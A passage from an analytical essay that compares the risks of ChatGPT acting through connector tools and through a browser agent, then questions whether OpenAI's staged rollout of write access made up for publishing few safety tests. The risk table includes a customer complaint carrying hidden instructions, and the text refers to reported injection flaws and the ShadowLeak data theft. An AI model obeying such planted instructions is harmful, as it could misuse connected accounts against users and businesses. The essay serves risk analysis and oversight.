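|---|---|---|
| The wrong customer gets the refund | The inputs may show only a payment number | The page probably shows the name and order |
| The amount is wrong | The exact number is visible, but the unit may not be | The page shows dollars, but the agent may mistype |
| The shop pays twice | ChatGPT may repeat a call that seemed to fail | The agent may click again while the page is loading |
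| The customer's complaint contains hidden instructions | ChatGPT may misuse any other connected tool | The agent may misuse any account it is signed in to |
| The message contains a private note about the customer | The assistant can read the text before approving it | The assistant can read it in the message box, if she is watching |
| The refund fails but the message still goes out | Possible, because these are separate calls | Possible, because these are separate sites |

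A tool can be safer than the browser if its developer builds in checks. The refund tool could show the customer's name, refuse a second refund on the same order, and cap refunds at $50, so that a misplaced zero couldn't return the full $400. A tool that accepted any payment number and any amount would be worse than the web page, which at least shows the name and the notices. Developer mode treated both kinds of tool alike. Whether ChatGPT uses a tool or the browser, the assistant can't unsend the message once Maria has read it, and she may have to ask Maria to return any money paid by mistake.

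### Whether releasing in stages makes up for less testing

OpenAI has a general policy of iterative deployment, which means releasing a product in stages and learning from how people use it. Applying this policy to write access is also a reconstruction, and the argument would be that OpenAI didn't need to publish detailed tests before each release because it started small, watched what happened and fixed problems before going further.

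The argument has some merit. ChatGPT could read from most services before it could write to them, and the write actions introduced in March 2026 were off by default in workspaces. OpenAI fixed the flaws that Radware and Zenity reported. Some problems are also hard to find in a laboratory because testers can't reproduce every company's database rules.

But for the policy to justify a wider release, OpenAI should have learned something from the previous stage that made the next one reasonable. The table shows the evidence OpenAI is known to have published for the main steps.

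| Step | Published evidence of safety | Published evidence of user preference |
|---|---|---|
| Developer mode, September 2025 | None for the feature; injection tests of GPT-5 a month earlier | None known |
| Writing through custom servers in workspaces, October 2025 | None known for this step | None known |
| Write actions for Google and Microsoft apps, March 2026 | None for the actions; a connector injection score for GPT-5.4 eight days earlier | None known |
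| Sending email from the chat, June 2026 | None known for this step | None known |
| Prompts only for important actions, June 2026 | None known | None known |
| Tasks that a new email can start, August 2026 | None known for this step | None known |
| Health data without a prompt each time, September 2026 | None known | Most Health users had already chosen this |
| Dots, September 2026 | Tests with hostile email and with changing limits on authority | None known |

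Only dots came with published safety tests of the feature itself. The Health figure is evidence only of what people find convenient. OpenAI writes in its whitepaper that its training has "measurably increased" resistance to prompt injection, but doesn't give the measurements.

OpenAI may well have better evidence that it hasn't published. It could know how often users refuse a proposed write or undo a completed one, and how often its monitors block a call. Publishing even one of these figures would make the defence much stronger, because outsiders could see what OpenAI had learned before it removed a safeguard.

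Learning from use also requires noticing when something goes wrong, and a theft like ShadowLeak leaves users nothing to report.

The order of the stages is another weakness. A cautious rollout would give the riskiest abilities to the best-protected users first. OpenAI did nearly the opposite with developer mode, which let individual subscribers, who had the fewest controls, write through unreviewed servers before workspaces with administrators could. Any harm would plausibly have been limited, because these subscribers were volunteers and probably few.

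OpenAI also released its browser agents in stages, yet it published system cards for Operator and ChatGPT agent, and later safety tests for dots. Staged release therefore can't by itself explain why the earlier connector releases came without published tests.
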